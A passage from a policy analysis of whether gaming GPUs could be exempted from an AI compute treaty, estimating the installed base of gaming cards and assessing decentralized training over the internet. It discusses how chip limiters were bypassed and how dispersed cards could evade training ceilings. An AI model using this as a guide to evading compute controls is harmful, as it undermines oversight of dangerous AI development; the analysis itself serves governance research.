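If engineers could design a chip that runs games well but AI poorly, the program could continue without taking anything from gamers. People who think this is possible point out that games and AI use arithmetic differently. A game mostly multiplies small matrices, often four-by-four, to move objects and the camera. AI models multiply matrices with thousands of rows, and the matrix units in data-center chips can process larger blocks at a time. A manufacturer could restrict gaming cards to small blocks, slow down their matrix units or give them less memory.

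Skeptics reply that graphics and AI both rely on linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and that a computer can break a large matrix multiplication into many small ones. Restricting a chip to small blocks would therefore slow training without preventing it. Figures for the RTX 4090 suggest that without matrix units, the card would fall back on its shaders and training would take about four times as long. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, they would make up that delay in about 15 months. Players would also lose DLSS. To slow training much further, the manufacturer would have to weaken the shaders, which draw the picture, or cut the video memory that games use to store detailed scenes.

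A less damaging approach would be to leave the hardware intact and add a limiter that recognizes training and slows it down. Nvidia tried this with cryptocurrency in 2021, when it began selling gaming cards that detected Ethereum mining and cut its speed by about half. By May 2022, free software had restored their full mining speed. Mining should have been easier to limit than training, because every Ethereum miner ran the same known calculation, while developers can change how they train a model.

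Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining is an imperfect guide to how well an AI limiter would work. Miners earned money every day from each card they unlocked, and Nvidia was protecting its supply to gamers rather than enforcing a treaty. An AI limiter could have stronger locks, and few gamers would have any reason to remove it. But the program would mainly need to stop skilled developers and hostile governments, who would try harder than miners did. Once someone found a working bypass, others could also download it and use it on every card of the same model.

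Instead of recognizing particular programs, a limiter could restrict how long the matrix units run at full speed, since a game uses them for only part of each frame while training uses them almost continuously. This would still slow legal uses that keep a card busy for hours, such as running an AI model at home or rendering a film with AI tools, and the limiter's designers would have to make it hard to switch off. For comparison, Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop controls for AI chips that could withstand covert tampering by competent governments, and they know of no significant progress since the estimate appeared.

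Testing could confirm that a card leaves the factory with the limits its maker promised. Alexander notes that American rules of January 2026 already require an outside laboratory to check the performance of certain AI chips. But a test cannot guarantee that nobody will unlock the card later. People who already own cards can also avoid a limiter by declining to install the update that contains it. Redesign is therefore a way to manage growth, as Plan A intends, but would do little about existing cards.

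Some computer owners also object to limiters in principle. They would rather use slower hardware from 10 or 20 years ago than a modern machine that restricts which calculations they can run. Others think a few hobbyists' preferences should count for little against a risk to everyone. The objection matters in practice because limiters work only if the people with the skills to remove them cooperate, and those people are the most likely to resent them.

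### Cards in different homes

Both proposals assume that cards in separate homes can't work together well enough to train a dangerous model. The MIRI draft would make such a group illegal if its combined speed exceeded that of 16 H100s, since cards that work on one job count as a cluster wherever they are. But enforcing this would require noticing the group, and the draft has no method for finding people who own one card each. Its argument that a violation takes two years applies only to 16 H100s, not to a larger number of chips that people might connect in secret.

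Alexander relies on the same assumption when he says that slow connections and small memories make consumer chips far less useful than their speed suggests. His evidence is that the largest decentralized run so far reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it ran on AI chips. A run of that size is well below the scale that would matter under Plan A, but it is almost at the MIRI draft's ceiling, which is about a thousandth of the frontier.

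By the draft's figures, ten thousand RTX 4090s have the combined speed of about 3,300 H100s. If they worked together as well as chips in a data center do, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in three and a half days. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run impractical for a secret project. For the exemption to be safe by that standard, connecting the cards over the internet would have to slow the run about 200-fold.

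## How much computing power gaming cards hold

Ten thousand RTX 4090s are a tiny part of the graphics hardware in people's homes. The often-quoted figure of "hundreds of millions" of gaming cards is probably right for all the graphics cards and gaming laptops still in use. Probably tens of millions of cards have at least 16 GB of memory, and a few million have 24 GB or more. Together, the hardware is about as fast as 10 to 28 million H100s, with 19 million as a reasonable middle estimate.

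### Cards sold and cards in use

The usual source for GPU sales is the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. It counts both discrete GPUs, which are separate chips with their own video memory, and integrated graphics, which are part of a computer's main processor and share its memory. *PC GPU shipments declined -3.6% quarter to quarter* (Peddie, 2026) reports shipments of 72.8 million PC GPUs of both kinds in the third quarter of 2026. That is a rate of nearly 300 million a year, but about three-quarters of them are integrated. Tom's Hardware's *Discrete graphics card sales hit four-year record despite soaring memory prices* estimates that manufacturers sold about 20 million discrete GPUs in the second quarter. Peddie reports that discrete shipments fell 8.4% in the third quarter, which would put them at about 18 million.

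Most discrete GPUs shipped are desktop cards. Manufacturers shipped 44.8 million of these cards in 2025 and 11.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). Peddie's quarterly figures imply about 35 million for 2024. Gaming laptops make up the rest of the discrete total, at about 7 million a quarter. These numbers are all approximate. Two of Peddie's releases, a week apart, give different figures for the latest quarterly fall in desktop card shipments, 4% and 9.9%. Some desktop cards go to workstations, servers and cryptocurrency mines rather than homes.

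Counting the cards still in use is harder. Manufacturers sold over 2.1 billion desktop cards between 2000 and mid-2023, according to a Jon Peddie Research release that TechPowerUp reposted, but most of those are surely scrap by now. The firm sells its figures for the installed base (the cards still in use), and its free releases give only forecasts, which have changed a lot. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Down in 3Q24* (2024) forecast 119 million desktop cards in use by 2028. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) raised that to 163 million after a strong recovery in sales. Peddie's *Q2’26 PC graphics AIB shipments increased 10% from last quarter* forecast 193 million by 2030.

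The last forecast equals four to five years of expected sales, so the firm seems to assume that a card stays in use for about that long. The firm also expects sales to decline slowly, which means today's installed base is probably within the same range.

At the start of 2024, Nvidia said that more than 100 million of its RTX GPUs, which have matrix units, were in use. Manufacturers have since sold roughly 185 million more discrete GPUs, most of them RTX models, while owners have thrown away some of the older ones. Tech4Gamers' *Nvidia* describes a marketing chart for the RTX 5050 in which Nvidia showed over 50 million gamers still using its cheaper cards from three older generations. Some of those cards, such as the RTX 3060, have matrix units, but others, such as the GTX 1650, do not and are almost useless for training.

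This is enough for three cases. All of them leave out cards without matrix units, and the share of such cards is a guess:

- **Low:** 119 million desktop cards and 60 million laptops, a third of them without matrix units, leaves about 120 million.
- **Middle:** 160 million desktop cards and 100 million laptops, a quarter of them without matrix units, leaves about 200 million.
- **High:** 193 million desktop cards and 120 million laptops, a tenth of them without matrix units, leaves about 280 million.

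### Which cards people have

The best evidence of which gaming GPUs people use comes from Valve's monthly hardware survey of users of Steam, its online store and the largest for PC games. In November 2026 the most common GPU was the RTX 5070, in 3.68% of systems, followed by the RTX 3060 at 3.57%, according to TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey*. The most common discrete AMD card, the RX 9070 XT, was in 1.68%. No model is common enough to represent the rest, and the 5070 does more than twice as many matrix operations per second as the 3060, so it makes more sense to group the cards by memory.

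In the survey's November results, 35% of systems had 8 GB of graphics memory, 21% had 12 GB, 17% had 16 GB and 2.3% had 24 GB, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). Most of the remaining systems had less than 8 GB or used integrated graphics.

Steam's figure for 16 GB cards is unreliable. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5070 Is Now More Popular Than RTX 4070* puts it at 8.13% in November 2025, and Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* puts it at 25.9% in July 2026. In November 2026 it fell by more than nine points in one month, although the list of models hardly changed. TechPowerUp suspects a reporting bug, while Judd (2026), in *Steam Hardware Survey*, suspects a sampling error or a change in how Steam detects memory.

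HotHardware argues convincingly that the July figure was too high. The most popular card sold with 16 GB was the RTX 5060 Ti, at 2.4%, and that share includes its 8 GB version because Steam doesn't separate the two. A quarter of all systems could hardly have had 16 GB cards when the individual models were so rare. HotHardware guesses that Steam was counting integrated graphics that borrow ordinary system memory, and perhaps misreading system memory as video memory in some cases. The estimates below therefore assume that 13–21% of modern gaming cards have 16 GB.

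The survey covers only Steam users who agree to take part, and its results change with the mix of respondents. TechPowerUp notes that the RTX 5070 also led in February and September, but both times the share of users running Steam in Simplified Chinese had jumped. The survey can show that 8 GB cards are much more common than 24 GB ones, but it can't estimate the number of either to within a few million.

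### The total

The table gives each memory class a typical 16-bit matrix speed, based on Nvidia's ratings. Cards with 12 GB range from 51 trillion FLOP/s (RTX 3060) to 160 trillion (RTX 4070 Ti), and the table uses 100 trillion for them. Cards with 24 GB or more range from 142 trillion (RTX 3090) to 419 trillion (RTX 5090).

| Video memory | Typical speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Low case (million cards) | Middle case (million cards) | High case (million cards) | Middle case (million H100-equivalents) |
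|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB or less | 60 | 72 | 105 | 130 | 6.4 |
| 10–12 GB | 100 | 30 | 55 | 80 | 5.6 |
| 16 GB | 150 | 16 | 34 | 60 | 5.2 |
| 24 GB or more | 300 | 2 | 6 | 10 | 1.8 |
| All cards | | 120 | 200 | 280 | 19 |

The middle case works out as follows:

(105 × 60 + 55 × 100 + 34 × 150 + 6 × 300) × 10^18 = 1.87 × 10^22 FLOP/s

1.87 × 10^22 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14) ≈ 19 million H100-equivalents

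The 10^18 is a million cards times a trillion operations. The same calculation gives about 10 million H100-equivalents in the low case and 28 million in the high case. In the middle case, the average card is a little less than a tenth as fast as an H100. The estimate probably somewhat overstates laptops' computing power, because a laptop chip usually runs slower than the desktop card with the same name.

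Cards with more memory are also faster, so their share of the computing power is larger than their share of the cards. In the middle case, cards with at least 24 GB make up 3% of the cards and 10% of the computing power. Cards with at least 12 GB hold about two-thirds of the computing power, and cards with at least 16 GB hold 37%, or 7 million H100-equivalents. That last share is 29% in the low case and 43% in the high case. If training needs 16 GB on every card, the usable total is between 3 and 12 million H100-equivalents.

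Using shader speeds instead gives a very different total. In the middle case, dividing the gaming cards' combined shader speed by the H100's matrix speed gives 4.7 million H100-equivalents instead of 19 million. Using shader speed for both the cards and the H100 gives about 70 million.

An older estimate that circulates online, 1.2 million H100-equivalents, is too low because of two mistakes, each of which makes it about four times too small. It assumes sales of 12 million cards a year for five years, but 12 million is roughly three months' sales of desktop cards. It also assumes 20 trillion FLOP/s per card, which is the shader speed of an RTX 2080.

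Other hardware in homes would add less. A PlayStation 5 can do about 20 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so 100 million of them would add 2 million H100-equivalents. A billion PCs with integrated graphics at 2 trillion FLOP/s each would add about as much. The roughly 60 million older cards that the middle case leaves out would add less than 1 million.

### Gaming cards and AI accelerators

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the world's AI accelerators totaled over 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The figure covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei that customers have received since 2022. It leaves out gaming GPUs, so it does not overlap with the total above. Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers rather than 16-bit ones, but this makes little difference to the comparison because the H100 and Nvidia's recent gaming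 cards are both twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

The stock has grown a lot since then. If it grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with Epoch's figure for sales growth, it would reach about 38 million by the end of the year. If it grew 3.3-fold, about the pace of the preceding years, it would reach 50 million.

Peddie's separate count of data-center GPUs supports a figure in this range. Manufacturers shipped 3.75 million in the third quarter of 2026, 29% more than in the second, and about 9 million in the first three quarters combined. If each were as fast as Nvidia's GB200, they would add 23 million H100-equivalents to the 15 million, for a total of 38 million. Some were slower, but the count leaves out Google's and Amazon's chips. The calculations below use 40 million.

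Gaming cards hold about a third of the combined total today, down from about half a year ago. Their share is falling because data centers are adding hardware much faster than gamers are. Manufacturers sold about 75 million discrete GPUs for PCs over the last four quarters. At 100 trillion FLOP/s each, those cards equal 7 to 8 million H100s. The third quarter's data-center GPUs alone equal more than 9 million H100s on the GB200 assumption.

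A retirement program could change that trend. Peddie blames the latest fall in desktop card sales on AI demand, which has absorbed the memory supply and pushed prices beyond what many gamers will pay. He expects sales of only 33.6 million cards in 2028. If a program stopped the production of accelerators, memory makers would need other customers. Gaming cards would probably get cheaper, and households would buy more than Peddie forecasts, unless the program also limited gaming card production.

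### What would be left

The next table shows the gaming cards' share of the combined computing power before a program and after two programs that collect only accelerators.

| | AI accelerators left (million H100-equivalents) | Gaming share, low case | Gaming share, middle case | Gaming share, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before a program | 40 | 20% | 32% | 41% |
| After removing 90% of accelerators | 4 | 71% | 83% | 88% |
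| After removing 99% of accelerators | 0.4 | 96% | 98% | 99% |

The number of gaming cards substantially affects the first row of the table but barely affects the last. If computing power is measured by speed alone, removing 99% of accelerators would cut the combined total by only about two-thirds, from 59 million to 19 million H100-equivalents.

However, total speed alone is a poor guide to the danger. The 1% of accelerators that such a program missed would together be as fast as 400,000 H100s. If one organization held them all in one place, with the direct links between them intact, it could finish a frontier training run of 10^27 FLOP in about a month. The government running the program would have good reason to look for these accelerators before collecting graphics cards from homes, even though the home cards would be nearly 50 times as fast in total.

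The middle total of 19 million H100-equivalents is also spread over some 200 million computers. No one can use more than a small fraction of it without other people's cards, and most owners have only one card, which they also want for games. A large total in homes therefore doesn't mean that a secret project has much computing power.

Gaming cards would be a risk even if the total were much smaller. On the MIRI draft's assumptions, about 340 average gaming cards would reach its training ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a year if they worked together without any losses. A frontier run would take about 340,000 cards, which is 0.17% of the cards in the middle case and 0.3% in the low case. Even if the estimate of the total were ten times too high, there would be far more cards than either run needs.

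## Whether home computers can train a large model together

Gaming cards in different homes are connected only through the internet, so how much they matter depends on how well they can train one model over slow connections. They now do this better than many skeptics expected. In 2026, volunteers with RTX 4090s, RTX 5090s and some professional cards helped train a model with 8.6 billion parameters, though the organizer supplied much of the hardware. The bigger public runs used data-center chips.

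### Why ordinary training needs fast links

The simplest way to share a training run is data parallelism, in which each computer trains its own copy of the model and merges its corrections with the others' after each step. Every parameter has its own correction, so each exchange involves as many numbers as the model has parameters.

According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), training a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way would take about 5,000 years over typical home connections, which upload at around 60 megabits per second. The model has 671 billion parameters, and the calculation assumes 14.8 trillion tokens of training text, 63 million tokens per step and 32 bits per correction:

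14.8 trillion ÷ 63 million ≈ 235,000 steps

2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days per step

235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The 2 accounts for each computer both sending its own corrections and receiving the combined ones. Faster graphics cards wouldn't shorten the 5,000 years, which is all transfer time. An H100's direct link could move one step's data in about six seconds. If home computers had to finish each exchange within ten minutes, they could train a model with at most about 600 million parameters.

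Engineers can also split a model by layers, the successive stages of its calculation, with each machine sending its results to the next. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) calculate that a model like theirs, with 8.6 billion parameters, produces 671 megabits of results at every handover for one passage of 4,096 tokens. A connection of 60 megabits per second would need about 11 seconds to send that, while a graphics card needs roughly a quarter of a second for its share of the arithmetic.

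Distance adds a delay that extra bandwidth can't remove, because signals in fiber travel at two-thirds the speed of light and lose time at every connection. For these reasons, Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil told the newsletter Transformer in 2025 that frontier training across ordinary computers was almost impossible. The newsletter's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* also reports his view that the internet is too unreliable. The 5,000-year figure supports his view if developers train in the usual way, but they have found several ways to send less data.

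### Sending less

Computers can exchange corrections less often. In DiLoCo, a method that Arthur Douillard and colleagues published in 2023, each computer trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the total change. Douillard's team found that waiting up to 500 steps between exchanges reduced the model's quality only slightly. Waiting 500 steps cuts the traffic 500-fold, which would reduce the 5,000 years to about ten.

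However, the copies drift apart between exchanges, and training becomes less efficient as the number of copies grows. Epoch AI cites tests in which going from one computer to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If every further eightfold increase causes the same loss, 10,000 computers would need about six times as much computation as a data center to produce an equally good model. This estimate is rough because it extrapolates from tests on only eight computers.

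Computers can also shrink each message. Rounding each correction from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic eightfold, which would turn the ten years into a little over one. A developer can go further by sending only the largest corrections. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run that sent 64 numbers out of every 4,096, using 2 bits for each number's value and 12 for its position. The compression is therefore:

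(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

Discarding this much information permanently would damage the model, so each computer keeps a running total of what it hasn't sent and adds it to the next round. This way, a small correction that keeps recurring eventually gets sent. Computers can also exchange different parts of the model at different times and keep training during the exchange.

Neither approach solves the memory problem, because every participant still needs the whole model. At 16 bits each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters alone take up more than 1,300 GB, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory.

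For gaming cards, the important development is a more efficient way to split a model. In *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024), Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that builds software for decentralized training, argued that the cards' small memory was not a fundamental obstacle. He pointed out that one layer of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model takes only about 2 GB. He also cited an experiment that trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model over 200-megabit connections at about half the normal speed.

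Pluralis has since built the system that Avraham and colleagues describe. Its model uses about 51 numbers instead of 5,120 to describe each token at each handover between machines, which cuts the data sent about a hundredfold. The next machine can reconstruct all 5,120 numbers exactly, because the design stops the layers from using anything that the 51 can't represent. This restriction gives the model less freedom to learn, leaving it with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters, compared with about 12 billion in an unrestricted network of the same shape.

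Several machines hold copies of the same layers so that the training run can continue when one of them leaves. To keep the copies similar, the machines average 5% of the parameters every 20 steps without pausing training, so each parameter is averaged once every 400 steps. Adding copies raises the risk that they will diverge, so Pluralis chose not to add machines to the slowest part of its pipeline.

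Splitting a model across machines works better as the model grows. If engineers double the width of each layer, the machines send each other twice as much data but do four times as much arithmetic, so they spend a smaller share of their time waiting for data. Epoch AI makes the same point, citing earlier research. The advantage shrinks if the larger model needs more machines to hold it, because each extra transfer between machines adds delay. No one has tested the net effect at frontier scale.

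### The public runs

The table compares the main public runs. The FLOP figures for Consilience and Covenant-72B are estimates based on the rule of thumb for training computation. Where possible, the last column gives scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25%.

| Run | Parameters | FLOP | Participants | Hardware | Quality against a centrally trained model |
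|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 machines | up to 112 H100s | MMLU 32.7%; Llama 2 7B scores 41.7% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | approved participants only | machines able to hold the whole model | MMLU 24.2%; K2 65B scores 65.5% |
| Pluralis 7.5B (2025) | 7.5 billion | — | open to volunteers | volunteers' GPUs | — |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | at least 70, up to 20 at a time | at least 8 B200s each | MMLU 67.1%; Llama 2 70B scores 65.6% |
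| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 3 × 10^22 | 330 machines, about 60 at a time | 55% RTX 4090s and 5090s, the rest professional cards, plus Pluralis's own machines | training error slightly above that of a central run of the same design |

The three runs in which each participant held a whole copy of the model used data-center hardware. INTELLECT-1, organized by the startup Prime Intellect, is described as a community effort. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that contributors had to rent H100s through the company's platform at about $20 an hour, and that the plan was to let them use their own hardware later. Consilience, from Nous Research, would take up 80 GB at 16 bits per parameter, so no participant could have held a copy on one gaming card. Each participant in Covenant-72B needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data-center chips of the Blackwell generation. Only the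 Pluralis runs were open to gaming cards.

Even in Pluralis-8B, only about a quarter of the GPUs were gaming cards. Volunteers could join only the five middle sections of the model. Pluralis ran the first and last sections on 24 machines of its own and put four more in each middle section, for a total of 44. About 60 volunteer machines were connected at a time, and the share that were 4090s or 5090s fell from about 49% in late May to 40% in late June. That is 24 to 29 gaming cards out of roughly 104 GPUs.

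Many of those gaming cards were probably not in ordinary gaming PCs either. The median volunteer machine had a 703-megabit download speed and 504 GB of system memory, whereas a gaming PC usually has 16 or 32 GB. Many volunteer machines once left the run at the same time, and Avraham and colleagues list an outage at a computing provider as one possible reason. The run shows that gaming cards can train a model over internet connections, but it is much weaker evidence that home PCs can.

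The best example of volunteers training a model on modest hardware is an older, smaller run. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) reports that volunteers with consumer hardware finished it in 22 days, while eight V100s, data-center GPUs that Nvidia introduced in 2017, would have taken more than three months. Each volunteer's computer held the whole model, which was possible only because the model was small.

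The quality of decentralized models has improved a great deal, at least in runs on data-center chips. An early version of Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored below Llama 2 7B, a smaller Meta model from 2023 trained on twice as much text. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) noted in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that the early decentralized models lagged behind others of their size, but cautioned that the developers had mainly been trying to prove that the method worked.

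Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, matched Llama 2 70B on MMLU with a little over half the computation. It did worse on some other tests, including HellaSwag, in which a model picks the sensible ending of a passage (80.6% against 84.3%). These results show that internet training can produce a good model for its size, but not that it is as efficient as training in a data center, because Covenant-72B's developers had access to better training data than Meta used in 2023.

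Pluralis-8B was a test of the system, and its final quality is harder to judge. Avraham and colleagues compared its training error with that of a central run that used the same compressed design and partial averaging. Their errors stayed close, which suggests that unreliable machines and slow connections did little harm. Because both runs used the compressed design, the comparison doesn't measure how much that design itself reduces quality.

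The system processed 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations of rated speed, 63% of what a cluster of H100s achieves on a model of similar size. Its volunteer-run sections did useful training arithmetic at about 20% of their cards' rated speed. The H100 cluster reaches only about 38% by the same measure, so the internet accounts for only part of the gap between 20% and full rated speed.

### Ordinary homes

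Most gaming cards have too little memory for the Pluralis-8B training run, which required 24 GB of video memory. About 6 million of the estimated 200 million modern gaming cards have that much. The run also required 80 GB of system memory, because the software stores the running history of corrections there to free space on the card. A different design could use cards with less memory by giving each one fewer layers, but the extra handovers between cards would add waiting time.

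Larger models are harder to split across home computers. DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers, averaging about 22 GB each, so a single layer would nearly fill an RTX 4090's memory and leave little room for the training computation. Developers would have to split individual layers across cards. This is easier with models like DeepSeek-V3 because most of their parameters belong to separate groups called experts, only a few of which process any given token. Researchers have experimented with placing the experts on different machines.

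Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to eliminate the handovers by giving each section of a model its own learning task. A computer can then train one section without waiting for the others, using a few gigabytes of memory. Their model's error was 1.36, close to the roughly 1.32 of a model trained in the normal way. But the models were tiny and the tests ran on data-center GPUs, so using BlockTrain on small cards is still an idea, and it has yet to train a useful large model.

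#### Connections

Typical home connections are also too slow to meet Pluralis's requirements. The company asked for download speeds of at least 200 megabits per second and estimated that a machine might need 113 to 186 megabits per second in each direction. Epoch AI's figure for home uploads is 60. In Pluralis's simulations, exchanges failed more often at 100 and 50 megabits per second. Households with fiber connections would qualify, but many with cable would not.

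Extra bandwidth above the 200-megabit minimum made no difference. Volunteer machines with delays of 60–80 milliseconds processed 40% fewer batches than those with delays under 20 milliseconds, partly because the machines with the shortest delays more often had L40S data-center cards.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants in Covenant-72B spent only 70 seconds exchanging data after every 20 minutes of computing, on connections limited to 500 megabits per second down and 110 up. These numbers are inconsistent, because even after 146-fold compression, one participant's update is about 16 gigabits, and downloading 16 of them at 500 megabits per second would take more than eight minutes. The reported time would make sense if the limits were in megabytes, which are eight times larger. In that case, each exchange would take home users much longer than 70 seconds, although a system that kept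 computing during the exchange could avoid most of the lost computing time.

#### Machines that come and go

Home computers would drop in and out of a training run, because gamers turn their PCs off and want to use their cards in the evening. In the Pluralis-8B training run, volunteers' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days, but the run kept its speed apart from two brief drops. When many machines left together, the training error jumped, but it came back down within a few thousand steps.

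The system handled this partly by making new machines wait. A machine that joined usually had an outdated copy of its layers of the model, so it spent 400 steps only receiving updates and another 100 computing results that were not used. At about 50 seconds a step, the wait lasted about seven hours. A PC that was available only for eight hours overnight would contribute for about one of them. Developers could shorten the wait by sending new machines a more recent copy, but this would take more bandwidth.

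Training also suffers when too many machines miss an exchange. In Pluralis's tests on a 1-billion-parameter model, learning slowed markedly when fewer than about 85% of the expected machines completed each round of averaging, and sped up again once the faulty machines were gone. In a simulated network, Toth and Oprisa found that their model learned as well with 86% of updates arriving on time as with all of them, but its quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% arrived on time.

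Mixed hardware was a smaller problem. The software sends faster machines more work, and in the 1-billion-parameter tests, training still worked when some machines handled ten times as much as others. An RTX 5090 is about eight times as fast as an RTX 3060, so the speed difference between most modern gaming cards is within that range. But the volunteers' cards in the main run varied much less, because the memory requirement excluded slower models.

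#### Electricity

Three RTX 4090s match one H100 in speed but draw up to 1,350 watts, compared with the H100's 700. Long argues that home computers can still compete on cost because they can run on cheap local power and avoid data-center cooling, which he estimates at about 40% of operating expenses. This is more plausible for computers beside a solar farm than for those in households paying retail electricity prices.

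Even so, the cost of electricity wouldn't prevent a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the ceiling in the MIRI draft. At the 20% efficiency of Pluralis's volunteers, the run would take about 4.2 million RTX 4090 hours and use 1.9 million kilowatt-hours. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost about $320,000, or $32 for each of 10,000 owners. The sixfold penalty in Epoch AI's extrapolation would raise each owner's share to about $190.

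#### Bad contributions

A faulty computer can send wrong numbers, and a hostile one can do so deliberately. If the other computers average those numbers in with their own, the whole model gets worse. Data centers also have faulty computers but rarely hostile ones.

Covenant-72B used a scoring system called Gauntlet, which applied some participants' updates to the model and measured whether its predictions improved. Gauntlet compared the improvement on text assigned to the participant with the improvement on other text, so someone who copied another participant's work would score badly. It also scaled down unusually large updates. On average, 24 participants submitted updates in each round and the run used updates from 17 of them, partly because the organizers wanted spare participants in case others dropped out.

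Pluralis checked that volunteers were running unmodified software and could revoke any volunteer's access. It also did the averaging only on its own machines, so a volunteer who disappeared partway through couldn't disrupt it for everyone else. These measures worked against ordinary failures, but the run didn't test them against a skilled attacker who controlled many machines.

Both projects depended on someone in charge. Kryś and colleagues call training decentralized only if it has no central coordinator, and they found in 2025 that nobody had fully achieved this. Avraham and colleagues say their own run, which needed particular Pluralis machines, wasn't fully decentralized either. A group of home users would therefore probably need an organizer with some reliable hardware. This would be much less hardware than a data center has, since 44 machines were enough for Pluralis.

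### Improving and running finished models

Much of the recent progress in AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which developers take a model that has already learned from text and train it further on problems with checkable answers. The model writes many attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and the developers adjust the parameters to make the successful attempts more likely.

Writing the attempts takes most of the computing time, and computers can do it separately. Each one downloads the model and sends back text, which is far smaller than a set of corrections. The computers can also work from a version a few steps out of date, so they don't have to wait for each new one. In INTELLECT-2, a Prime Intellect project, more than 800 machines wrote attempts with a 32-billion-parameter model, using four times as much computation as the machines that adjusted it.

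A home user's computer would still need to hold the model in memory. At 16 bits per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Rounding the parameters to 4 bits cuts this to 16 GB, which fits on a 24 GB card, but makes the model slightly less accurate. Downloading the 16-bit version over a 200-megabit-per-second connection takes about 43 minutes, so frequent updates would be inconvenient but possible.

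Kryś and colleagues cite tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they don't know whether decentralization was to blame. Prime Intellect trained the larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a central facility. Even so, gaming cards are better suited to further training than to training from scratch, and thousands of them could help improve a strong published model that was trained elsewhere. The MIRI draft's separate limit on further training of existing models therefore matters more for gaming cards than its general ceiling does.

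Running a trained model is easier still if it fits on one card, because the owner needs no network. A larger model can be split between homes, but each new token then has to pass through all of them in turn. If ten homes held a model and each handover took 14 milliseconds, the network alone would limit a conversation to about seven tokens a second. That is slow for an agent working through a long task, although the homes could serve many users at once because different machines can work on different requests.

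Toth and Oprisa propose models that refine a whole passage on each trip through the machines instead of producing one token per trip. They tested the serving speed of a network with up to 75.8 billion parameters on three data-center GPU machines connected by the public internet, and found it faster than the usual method. Startups want to pay gamers to run finished models on idle PCs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks*, but nobody has yet shown that the business is profitable.

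### How far it could scale

In December 2025, Epoch AI concluded that decentralized training is probably technically feasible at frontier scale, but that its developers are unlikely to gather enough computing power this decade. The largest decentralized runs at that point had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train Grok 4.

The first half of that conclusion relies on combining methods that developers have mostly tested separately. INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates every 100 steps and rounded them to 8 bits. Epoch AI estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large, and that exchanging data while the computers keep working would double that size. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so computation grows with the square of the model's size. The two changes would therefore allow 64 × 4 = 256 times as much computation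 as INTELLECT-1 used, or about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

That is 15 times the MIRI ceiling but still about 65 times less than GPT-6 Astra. To reach the frontier, developers would need further savings, for example from exchanging updates less often or splitting the model between participants. Epoch AI's optimism about this is a forecast, though a reasonable one given how many methods remain untried at scale.

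Decentralized training runs grew about 600,000-fold between 2020 and 2025, or 20-fold a year, while frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts they will, because past volunteer projects and cryptocurrency networks suggest that today's networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold before running out of people willing to contribute chips.

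The 2026 runs are stronger evidence that training over the internet is feasible than that home computers can supply enough computation. Covenant-72B showed that internet training could produce a competitive model, and Pluralis-8B showed that gaming cards could help train a model too large for most of them to train alone. These results weaken Erdil's argument that the internet is too slow and unreliable, at least for models of this size. But Covenant-72B used only about half the computation of the MIRI ceiling, and Pluralis-8B used less than INTELLECT-1 did in 2024. At the speed Pluralis-8B achieved, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take three and a half years.

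More cards would shorten the training time. Under the MIRI draft's assumptions, 10,000 RTX 4090s would need three and a half days, and exempting gaming cards is safe only if the internet slows them about 200-fold. Pluralis's volunteer machines were about five times slower than the draft assumes, which would lengthen the run to 17 days. If Epoch AI's sixfold penalty also applied, the slowdown would be 30-fold and the run would take about 15 weeks. The penalty may be smaller for a split model, because fewer machines hold copies of the same part, but nobody has tested this with 10,000 gaming cards.

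Smaller groups would also be enough if they had more time. With cards that have at least 24 GB of memory, a year-long run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 530 cards at the efficiency of Pluralis's volunteers, or 3,200 with the full sixfold penalty. A frontier run of 10^27 FLOP in the same time would take 530,000 cards without the penalty and 3.2 million with it. In the middle estimate, 3.2 million is more than half of all gaming cards with that much memory.

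## Who could bring enough cards together

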